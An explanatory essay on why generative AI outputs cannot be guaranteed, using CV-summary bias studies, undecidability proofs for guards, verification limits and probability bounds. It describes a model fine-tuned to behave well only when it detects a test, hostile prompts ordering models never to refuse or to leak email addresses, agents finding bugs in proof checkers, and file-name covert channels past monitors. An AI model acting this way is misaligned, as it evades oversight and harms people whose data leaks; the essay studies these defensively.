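# Why the outputs of generative AI cannot be guaranteed, and what follows for discrimination and privacy

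## How a generative model produces an output, and what it would mean to guarantee one

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or actions by drawing from a probability distribution learned from examples. A trained system of this kind is called a generative model, and the text-producing models behind chatbots are also called large language models. Developers can make a generative model behave as they intend most of the time, but they cannot guarantee that every output will be as intended. This is serious when the output concerns a particular person, such as a job applicant, a patient, or someone whose home address was in the training text.

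An employer who asks a language model to summarise several hundred CVs for one post wants to be sure that a candidate's name will not affect the result. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Bias in the Tails*. They built 1,073 artificial CVs, attached names that Americans associate with different races and genders, and had four models write nearly a million summaries, in matched sets where only the name varied. The sentences that reported a candidate's experience stayed largely stable. The closing sentence, which judged how well the candidate suited the job, usually changed little but in rare cases changed a lot. For one chief executive's post, the same CV yielded "the ability to direct staff" under one name and only "staff management" under another. When a second model scored one set of full summaries out of ten, with a pass mark of six, about 4.4%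 of pairs of names got opposite decisions on the same CV.

That figure calls for caution because the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Also, most of the CVs whose output changed strongly under a different name also got a different output when rerun under the same name. An earlier test of CV summaries, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), found almost no differences when names signalled gender and more when they signalled race. For one model, Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the comparisons by race were statistically significant. The employer cannot predict from either study what will happen with the next CV.

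### From tokens to a response

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats this step with the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. Each set of scores depends on all the text so far, including the employer's instructions, the whole CV with the name at the top, and whatever the model has already produced.

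The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper on a program that computes firm limits on what a language model may produce, write it in essentially this form:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the sequence has a probability of 0.27, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A summary of 100 tokens, each 95% likely given the tokens before it, has a probability of only about 0.6%. The rest of the probability is spread over a great many other summaries, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of that length. The probabilities that a model assigns to all its possible responses to a prompt make up its output distribution. Most of those responses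 each have a probability close to zero, and someone who tries a prompt twenty times will see only twenty of the more likely ones.

The step from scores to probabilities uses a formula called softmax. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As Real Python, a tutorial site for programmers, explains, temperature works by dividing the scores before softmax; raising it flattens the distribution, and lowering it concentrates probability on the favourites. Suppose that only three tokens could follow the words "The candidate is": "experienced" with a score of 2, "competent" with 1 and "abrasive" with 0.

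| Temperature | "experienced" | "competent" | "abrasive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the unwanted word much rarer, but it would still appear about sixteen times in a thousand such summaries. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so no positive temperature removes a token altogether. Developers often add a cut-off that sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero before the draw. But the cut-off depends only on probability, so an objectionable word with a high score can still be drawn.

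At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the model takes the most probable token each time. If "abrasive" has the highest score for a particular CV, this setting makes the model certain to choose it. The setting doesn't ensure repeatable results either. Anthropic's *migration guide*, written for programmers moving to newer Claude models, says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". The employer may also be unable to change the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature but the default, and a user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message to the same effect for one of that company's models.

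Image generation also involves chance. Most image generators start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture for the same request.

### Written rules and trained weights

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule. If a program ranks applicants by years of relevant experience, an auditor can read the few lines of code that do the ranking and see that they do not use the applicant's name. That conclusion holds for every CV the program could receive.

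A language model has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from its weights, numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on further examples of the behaviour they want. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more sample texts and training makes outputs resembling the higher-ranked ones more likely. Anthropic lists among its goals a model that "will not be offensive or discriminatory". Training makes outputs that fit this goal more likely, at least on prompts like those used in training, but no part of the weights states it as a rule, so an auditor has no rule to read that would show whether the model meets the goal for all CVs.

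One easy remedy is for the employer to use ordinary code to delete the name before the CV reaches the model. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They had Llama-2-7B summarise CVs without names, added the names afterwards, and passed the summaries to another model acting as the hiring manager. The simulated decisions were significantly less biased than when the summarising model had seen the names. But deleting the name leaves other clues to sex or religion in the text, such as a women's college or a mosque's youth club, and many other tasks, such as replying to a customer's letter, need the name.

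### Three promises that sound alike

Here, a guarantee means a proved statement about a system's behaviour that holds under stated assumptions. When a vendor promises that a model "will not discriminate", that could mean any of three different things.

"Never, on any input" covers every CV, every instruction and every random draw. No number of successful trials can prove it, because a single counterexample would refute it. An auditor can make this promise about the experience-ranking program, and it is what most people understand "guarantee" to mean.

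A guarantee that the model will break the rule "with probability at most p on this prompt" is far narrower. It covers one CV and one instruction, and it limits the total probability of all the responses that would break the rule. Someone who has the model's weights can work on that total directly, because the model gives the probability of each next token. Even a rigorous limit does not cover the next applicant, whose CV makes a different prompt.

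A guarantee that a model will fail "at most this often in typical use" limits its failure rate over many prompts, and that rate depends on which prompts count as typical. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicant summaries are unfair. Those failures might be spread roughly at random across the applicants, or they might all fall on 50 people who share a background, for whom the model fails every time. The overall rate is 0.5% either way. A rate measured in typical use also offers little assurance against someone who searches for prompts that cause failure. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend that rule-makers specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it assumes, instead of requiring that a system never produce a kind of content defined by its meaning or effect.

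The last two claims are easy to confuse, as a result from Wadhwa and colleagues shows. They tested whether five models would reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails, under instructions designed to provoke a leak. For each model, they found with 95% confidence that the chance of a leaked address was above 10% on at least 42% of such prompts. The 10% refers to the chance of a leak on a single prompt, while the 42% is a share of deliberately hostile prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a leak.

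All three claims need a specification, meaning a statement of intended behaviour precise enough for a program to check. Wadhwa and colleagues use an "oracle", a program that reads a complete response and returns a pass or a fail. Their oracle for toxic language fails a response if the classifier Detoxify gives it, or any opening stretch of it, a score of 0.5 or more. A proof built on that oracle is about Detoxify's scores, so it does not rule out insults that Detoxify misses. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their results hold only relative to the specification chosen.

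The employer's wish is harder to put in this form, because a single summary cannot show whether the name made a difference. The word "abrasive" may be there because of the name, or because an outcome with a 1.6% chance happened to occur. A precise version has to compare two output distributions. It would require every possible summary of the same CV, leaving aside the name itself, to have the same probability under any two names. This is so strict that a shift from "skilled" to "capable" would violate it even if no recruiter would ever act on the difference. Loosening it means deciding which differences matter and how large they may be, and those decisions about fairness cannot be derived mathematically.

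### Discrimination and personal data

Discrimination takes two forms. One is treating people differently because of a legally protected trait, such as race or gender. The other is a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without good justification. Zollo and colleagues (2024) describe the corresponding US doctrines as disparate treatment and disparate impact, while European and British lawyers speak of direct and indirect discrimination. If a model writes a less favorable summary because a name sounds Hispanic, that is different treatment. If it praises unbroken employment, it may disadvantage women who took time out to raise children, even though gender appears nowhere in the text. US law can excuse such a disparity if the practice serves a business purpose, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose as well. Both doctrines developed around decisions, such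 as whom to hire or whether to grant a loan. A summary can influence these decisions but is not itself a decision, so its legal status is less clear. Choosing a numerical test is also difficult, because the usual statistical definitions of fairness conflict with one another.

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, a definition similar to the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It can be public, like a work email address on a web page. It can also leave out the person's name, since a job title, an employer and a small town may together identify someone. Opinions count as well as facts, so a model's written judgement of a candidate's fitness for a job is personal data about that candidate. This definition is much broader than anything a program can readily check. Wadhwa and colleagues tested for leaks with a list of 3,294 Enron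 email addresses, so a response that revealed a person's illness or home address would have passed.

People who agree on how these models work still disagree about what a developer may promise. Amer and colleagues argue that no general guarantee is possible, because for some policies no program can block every forbidden output of an unrestricted model and still let every permitted one through. Wadhwa and colleagues take the view that narrower guarantees can be proved, such as an upper limit on the chance of a violation on a given prompt. Others would say that an employer may rely on a model without proof, as people rely on most other tools, if it errs rarely in tests that resemble its real use.

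## The case that no general guarantee is possible

An employer can use a guard, a program that inspects each of the model's outputs before it reaches the reader and either blocks it or passes it. The guard may be a list of banned phrases, a classifier that recognises abusive text, or a second language model that checks the first model's outputs. Existing guards let some bad outputs through and block some harmless ones. Amer and colleagues proved that, for some rules, better engineering cannot completely remove these errors.

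In this argument, a rule, or policy, is a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and all other outputs are permitted. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive. An exact guard has both properties, which is what most customers would take "a perfect guardrail" to mean.

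### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite text, given the right prompt and random draws. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids that text. Otherwise, it is undecidable.

Half of the proof is immediate: if the algorithm exists, the employer can use it as the guard. For the other half, suppose that somebody already has an exact guard, and take any text whatever. Then:

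1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random draws, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. Because the model can produce every text, this search must end.
2. Run the guard on the text, together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read off the answer. The guard is exact, so it blocks the text if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise.

These steps would take too long to be practical, but they always finish with the right answer, so they are an algorithm that decides the policy. An undecidable policy has no such algorithm, so it can't have an exact guard.

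Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, and a permissive one only by letting forbidden outputs through.

The theorem does not depend on randomness. The proof treats a model's random draws as another input and considers only which texts the model can produce, not how likely each one is. The theorem even covers a completely predictable program that copies its prompt to the screen, because that program can produce every text. Making a model repeatable would therefore not avoid this result, and adding randomness to the guard would not avoid it either. Amer and colleagues show that if the policy is undecidable, any guard that uses randomness but always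 finishes will be wrong with a probability of at least one half on some output.

### Policies about what a program does

How widely the argument applies depends on which policies are undecidable, and many are not. A program can quickly check a text for banned phrases or for any email address on a fixed list, so exact guards exist for both. But policies about what an output does when a computer runs it can be undecidable. Language models now write a great deal of code, and an employer might ask one for a script that sorts job applications. A sensible policy would forbid any script that sends an applicant's file outside the company.

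Checking this policy runs into the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. If some algorithm D could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses D to determine whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. The contrary program loops forever if D outputs "finishes" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, D's output is wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

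The script policy has the same difficulty. For any program M, there is a script that first runs M with no outside effects and then, if M finishes, emails an applicant's file to a stranger. This script breaks the policy if and only if M finishes, so a guard that judged every such script correctly would solve the halting problem. The policy is therefore undecidable, and no exact guard for it exists if the model can write any script.

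Showing that a script is safe is harder than showing that it is unsafe. Anyone can confirm that a script breaks the policy by running it in isolation until it sends the email, but a script that hasn't sent the email yet may still do so later. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true, so a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to clear the program.

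Confidentiality is even harder to verify. Pérez-Acle defines a program as confidential if it publishes the same material whichever of two secrets it holds. No procedure can confirm every confidential program, and none can confirm every leaky one, because an observer cannot tell a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow. These proofs assume that programs have unlimited time and memory, and they allow the gatekeeper to read the code and take unlimited time.

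Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953 when he proved that any property of what programs compute is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied this theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and concluded that no filter can reliably recognise every output that describes an impermissible program. Amer and colleagues restate Rice's theorem for the actions a program takes, since a program can do damage without returning a result. They also extend the argument from behaviour to truth. A policy that forbids every false sentence of ordinary arithmetic and no true one is undecidable by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

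None of this covers every policy about meaning. A recruiter who reads a summary doesn't execute arbitrary programs exactly, as a machine would, and nobody has proved that "unfair to the candidate" is undecidable. The script policy also becomes easy to enforce if the employer doesn't insist on judging scripts in advance, because a program can watch each action and block the forbidden email just before it is sent, without predicting what the script will do.

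### Limited length, limited time and rare errors

Real models stop at a maximum length, whereas the theorem assumes no limit. With a limit there are only finitely many possible outputs, so the forbidden ones form a finite list, and a program that checks outputs against that list is an exact guard. Amer and colleagues accept this but add that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. Somebody would have to compile the list by other means, and even for short summaries it could be far too long to write out. A shorter program might do the same job, but the theorem leaves open whether one exists for any particular system.

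Time limits have a similar effect. If a rule covers only the first T steps of a program, a gatekeeper can check it by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs. This is practical for a script that takes a minute, provided that the trial run uses the same data as the real one, but it defeats the purpose of checking beforehand if the program is meant to run for months.

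Cryptography provides a stronger reply to the length objection. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, even where an exact filter exists in principle. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of computing time to solve. Requiring a fast filter is reasonable, because a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to check the filter itself. A companion result covers filters on outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it defines harm by a standard that neither the filter nor the model can access.

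Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million by using a flaw in software on the Ethereum network that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason not to rely on an outside filter to protect something valuable from an attacker. But it is weak evidence about an employer's own summaries, because nobody has built the model to defeat the filter.

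Glukhov and colleagues also have a result for outputs of limited length. They acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, so they consider what the recipient can decode. A forbidden text is just as harmful in a code the recipient can read. If the guard can't determine which codes those are, any harmless-looking output might be a forbidden text in code. A guard that must never be fooled then has to either block everything or pass everything. This doesn't contradict the finite list, because whether a text is forbidden now also depends on the recipient. The result assumes a model that can apply any code on instruction and a recipient who wants the forbidden content. That recipient could be an insider trying to extract home addresses, but not a recruiter reading a summary in plain English.

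Another objection is that the theorem concerns the number of errors, not how often they occur. Infinitely many texts can together have a probability close to zero. Amer and colleagues point out that for any pattern of use and any tolerance, say one in a million, some finite collection of texts contains all but a millionth of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in a million uses. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But to build it, somebody must find out which texts in the collection are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every collection.

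Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the hard cases are adversarial, not typical. Random programs are not much like the code people ask for, so the simulations give little idea of error rates in an office. Still, the impossibility proofs give no reason to think that such errors are common. The proofs matter most where someone is looking for failures and needs to find only one.

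### Certifying the model instead of its outputs

Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for certifying arbitrary models once, before release, which a developer might hope to use instead of guards. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) considers a verifier that reads any model's code and reports whether all its outputs would satisfy a "judge", a program that returns pass or fail. Somebody could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code, produces a failing output if the verdict is favourable, and produces only passing outputs if it is not. The verifier would be wrong about that model whichever verdict it gave.

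Melo and colleagues conclude optimistically that developers should stop trying to certify arbitrary models and instead build systems that provably halt. If a system is certain to halt, the judge can check each output and replace any that fails with a harmless stock answer, so every output of the combined system passes the judge's check.

The proposal is sound, but it moves the difficulty to checking the outputs. Chatbots with a length limit already halt. An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so in principle a tester could try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits each. For inputs of just 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of plain text, that would take about 10⁹⁰ trials. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, points out that agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, are not guaranteed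 to halt unless the designer also limits the number of calls. Melo and colleagues consider the greatest obstacle to be writing the judge, a program that recognises a bad output.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting secures a guarantee only for one system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The argument applies to systems that can compute anything a computer can and that modify themselves without limit. A CV summariser with fixed weights does not modify itself, so the argument does not apply to it directly. But its developer will eventually replace it with a new version, and a certificate for the old weights will not cover the new ones.

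For fixed networks, the barrier is computing time more than undecidability. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no verification procedure can have three properties at once: never certifying a misaligned system, covering all inputs, and running in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Any two are achievable together. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking every allowed input is coNP-complete even for networks only four units wide. No algorithm can then do it quickly in all cases unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output with no limit on the number of runs, even estimating its worst result is undecidable.

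These are statements about the worst case. A particular network may be easy to verify, just as many particular programs provably halt.

### What testing cannot distinguish

Developers mostly test their models rather than try to prove anything about them. The limit on testing does not depend on undecidability and would remain even if the tester had unlimited computing power. Suppose two models produce the same summaries with the same probabilities for all 10,000 CVs in a test set. One also treats all other applicants fairly, while the other writes worse summaries for applicants who mention a mosque's youth club, which no test CV does. Any given set of test results is equally likely from either model, so no method of scoring the results can tell the models apart, and repeating the tests does not help.

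Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves this in general form. The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions and that the tester cannot rule out the bad model in advance. The paper focuses mainly on models that respond to signs of being tested. To demonstrate this behavior, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt plainly showed that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. This proves that such models can exist but does not show how often they arise by accident.

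The same paper also contains a more hopeful result, which limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. If the model's input carries I bits of information about which of the two it is in, the frequency of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). If I is zero, the model must behave in use as it does under test. But even 0.005 bits allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. A tester gains more from using real CVs, in the format that recruiters submit, than from adding thousands of artificial ones.

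*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) finds that the number of examples needed to completely certify a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can grow exponentially with the length of the input. This can happen even when the network is only slightly larger than its task requires. Allowing a small error rate makes certification easier, but a small share of an exponentially large set of inputs can still be an exponentially large number of failures.

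The theorem is not a universal impossibility result, and Santos-Grueiro does not present it as one. A tester can still estimate how often the model fails in real use by drawing cases at random from that use, and a tester who can inspect the weights has evidence beyond the model's behaviour.

### "Harmful" and "private" as specifications

Every result so far starts from a policy that is already defined, but a vendor's promise usually contains words such as "harmful", "fair" or "private", and nobody has a complete formal definition of any of them. For example, a letter from an applicant's doctor can appropriately name her illness, but a summary for her employer should not. The wording may be the same in both, so a guard that checks only the text cannot distinguish them. Adding the recipient to the rule helps, but other cases depend on consent or on whether she has already made the fact public.

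Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that such words have no single, stable target. People disagree about values, their behaviour is poor evidence of what they want, and their standards change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. Even correcting bias requires contestable choices. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method for removing gender stereotypes from numerical representations of words. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required a person to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* argues mathematically that once there are enough objectives to agree on, no amount of computing power removes the work of reaching agreement,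 so designers have to drop some objectives or rank them.

The usual answer is to settle the definition by a fair process rather than look for the correct one. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but notes that somebody must then define a fair process. A vague rule can still be useful, since courts apply vague words every day without a formal definition. But a proof can cover only a written substitute for "private", just as Detoxify's scores are only a substitute for "toxic".

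### How much of the claim survives

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", but its arguments do not establish this. It argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet could make it safe only with examples that presuppose such a list. This shows that examples alone cannot prove a model safe. A model could still be safe, because it can generalise correctly from incomplete examples, and a proof of safety can rest on something other than examples. The paper also relies on how hard verification is in the worst case, which does not rule out verifying many individual systems.

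More narrowly, no single method can take any model and any clearly written policy and produce a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted. When the policy concerns what unrestricted programs do, such a method is mathematically impossible, so better engineering will not help. A vendor can still offer a guarantee if it limits the promise to a decidable policy, to programs with a time limit, or to a guard that blocks more than it should.

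The undecidability theorem matters least for the employer's CV summaries, because the summaries are short, a person reads them, and no one has shown that the relevant policy is undecidable. The stronger reasons to doubt a guarantee are that a vendor cannot test every CV and that "unfair" has no definition a program can check.

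## The case that narrower guarantees can be proved

The impossibility results rule out a single method that works for every model and every policy, but they allow proofs about particular systems. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to an argument from undecidability, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can prove what this program will do, even though no algorithm can predict what every program will do. People who believe in provable guarantees can therefore accept all the theorems and still make narrower promises, limited to the form of an output, to outputs that come with a proof, to a list of actions, or to a probability.

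### Restricting the form of the output

Constrained generation adjusts the model's probabilities before each random draw of a token. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid response, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the rest so they add up to one. Suppose an employer asks a model whether a candidate has managed a team and accepts only "yes" or "no". If the model gives "yes" 50%, "no" 20% and hedges such as "possibly" 30%, the constraint raises "yes" to 71% and "no" to 29%, and nothing else can appear.

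This guarantee holds for every CV and every random draw because it comes from ordinary code, which an auditor can read. Code can also guarantee much more than one-word answers. Amer and colleagues point out that a program can check whether brackets are correctly nested, which takes a somewhat more powerful method than searching for banned phrases. JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, has nested brackets. A constrained model can therefore always return a valid JSON record with the fields the employer's software expects, provided it finishes before the length limit.

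Constraints can provide a little privacy. If the program forbids all digits, no summary can contain a phone number in figures, although the model could still spell one out in words. But an answer in a valid form can still be wrong or unfair. A model can output "no" more often for one group of names even when every output is valid JSON. In the yes-or-no example, the constraint also hides the model's uncertainty from the recruiter, because the probability of the hedged answers has moved to "yes" and "no". And as Wadhwa and colleagues note, anyone who has the weights can remove the constraint, so the guarantee covers the employer's system but not the model itself.

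### Checking the output instead of the model

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

People could trust the result without a guarantee about Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude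 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a further check found the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof was checked faster than people could understand it. The November 22 draft of Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

A proof checker is software and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding them, including in Lean's own checker. Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate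 con-leche into a second programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in a checker unless explicitly told to, though some people had worried that agents might do this instead of writing the proofs they were asked for.

A checker also confirms only the statement it is given. Xena's blog post for mathematicians, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easily that statement can be wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is three or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the resulting statement is false, but Lean accepts it as well-formed. The post also examines 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI published with Lean code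 in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A comparable checker for fairness would need a formal statement of "fair" that experts accept, as they accept Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It would also need a certificate, equivalent to the proof, that covers the summaries the model could have written if the CV had carried a different name. A more limited checker could require the model to cite a line of the CV for every claim and use ordinary code to confirm that the line exists. Someone would still have to judge whether the line supports the claim and whether the model selected lines fairly.

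Privacy is easier to guarantee when the rule concerns who may open which record. Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, has a language called Cedar for writing such rules. According to Lean's website, the company builds a working model of Cedar in Lean, proves security properties of the model, and tests the production code against it. An employer could use such rules to let only the payroll department open home addresses, so that the summarising model never receives them. But the rules protect only data that somebody has labelled, so they would not cover an unlabelled mention of an illness in a candidate's cover letter.

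### Stopping listed actions

No guard that reads scripts in advance can correctly decide, for every script, whether it will email applicants' files to outsiders. But a monitor, a program that watches each action an agent takes, can enforce a ban on such emails by stopping them before they are sent. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor prevents every forbidden action and never interrupts a run that stays within the rules. The proof assumes that someone has listed the forbidden actions and that the monitor can see and stop every action. In practice, the monitor may miss an action or be unable to stop it. For example, an agent allowed to write to a shared folder could pass information to an outsider through the names of its files.

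The guarantee also disappears when the harm lies in the content of a permitted action. If the agent may write to applicants but must not send them anything false, the monitor has to check whether each message is true before it is sent, which brings back all the difficulties of a guard. The employer can sometimes avoid this by controlling a later action. For example, software can block every rejection that a person has not approved, even though it cannot reliably determine whether a summary is fair.

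Monitors of this kind cannot enforce every rule about actions either. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop a program, it can enforce only rules that a finite series of actions can break. A ban on outside emails meets this condition, but a requirement that every applicant eventually receive a reply does not, because the reply could still come however long an applicant has waited.

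Monitors are therefore more useful against leaks than against discrimination. Sending a file to a stranger is a single visible event, whereas rejecting an applicant is a permitted action, and any discrimination may appear only when someone compares many rejections.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

When the concern is the text itself, a developer can give up on "never" and prove a limit on how likely a violation is. Wadhwa and colleagues' program, BEAVER, computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to one prompt will pass an oracle, the program that judges complete responses. It works as follows:

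1. Start with an empty response, which holds all the probability.
2. Choose the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If that text is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add each continuation as a new branch. If it is complete, run the oracle and record a pass or a fail.
4. Update the two bounds and repeat, until every unresolved text has a probability below a chosen tolerance or the computing budget runs out.

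The branches form a token tree, and the texts at their ends make up the frontier. The probabilities of these texts always add up to one. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts that have passed. The upper bound also includes the probability of the unresolved texts, since all of them might still pass.

Suppose that the texts that have passed have a total probability of 0.70, those that have failed 0.12, and those still unresolved 0.18. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 0.70 and 0.88. If the developer requires at least 0.90, the prompt falls short however the unresolved texts turn out, and Wadhwa and colleagues call it risky. They call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches the threshold, and open if the threshold lies between the bounds.

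Their paper illustrates the search with a toy model that answers a request to list files. The oracle forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER runs the model eight times and judges four complete responses:

| Response judged | Its probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | pass | 0.30 | 1.00 |
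| `ls` | 0.18 | pass | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | pass | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | fail | 0.58 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.90, this prompt remains undecided by a margin of 0.01. But any response that begins with `rm` or `chmod` is bound to fail, so BEAVER can reject both branches without completing them. Together they hold 0.17 of the probability, so the upper bound drops to 0.83, which is below the threshold and makes the prompt risky.

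Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the bounds are correct after every step, so a tester can stop at any time. They also prove that no method extending one text per run of the model can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

They tested five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on 300 prompts per task. In the secure-code task, the model continued a C or C++ file that stopped just before a line known to be insecure. The oracle looked for patterns typical of insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model completed a sentence chosen to provoke abuse, and Detoxify judged the result. Every prompt also included hostile instructions, such as an order never to refuse. With a threshold of 0.90, BEAVER sorted the prompts like this:

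| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's performance on one task does little to predict its performance on the other. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but on secure code it is close to Gemma-3-12B, which almost always fails the toxicity test.

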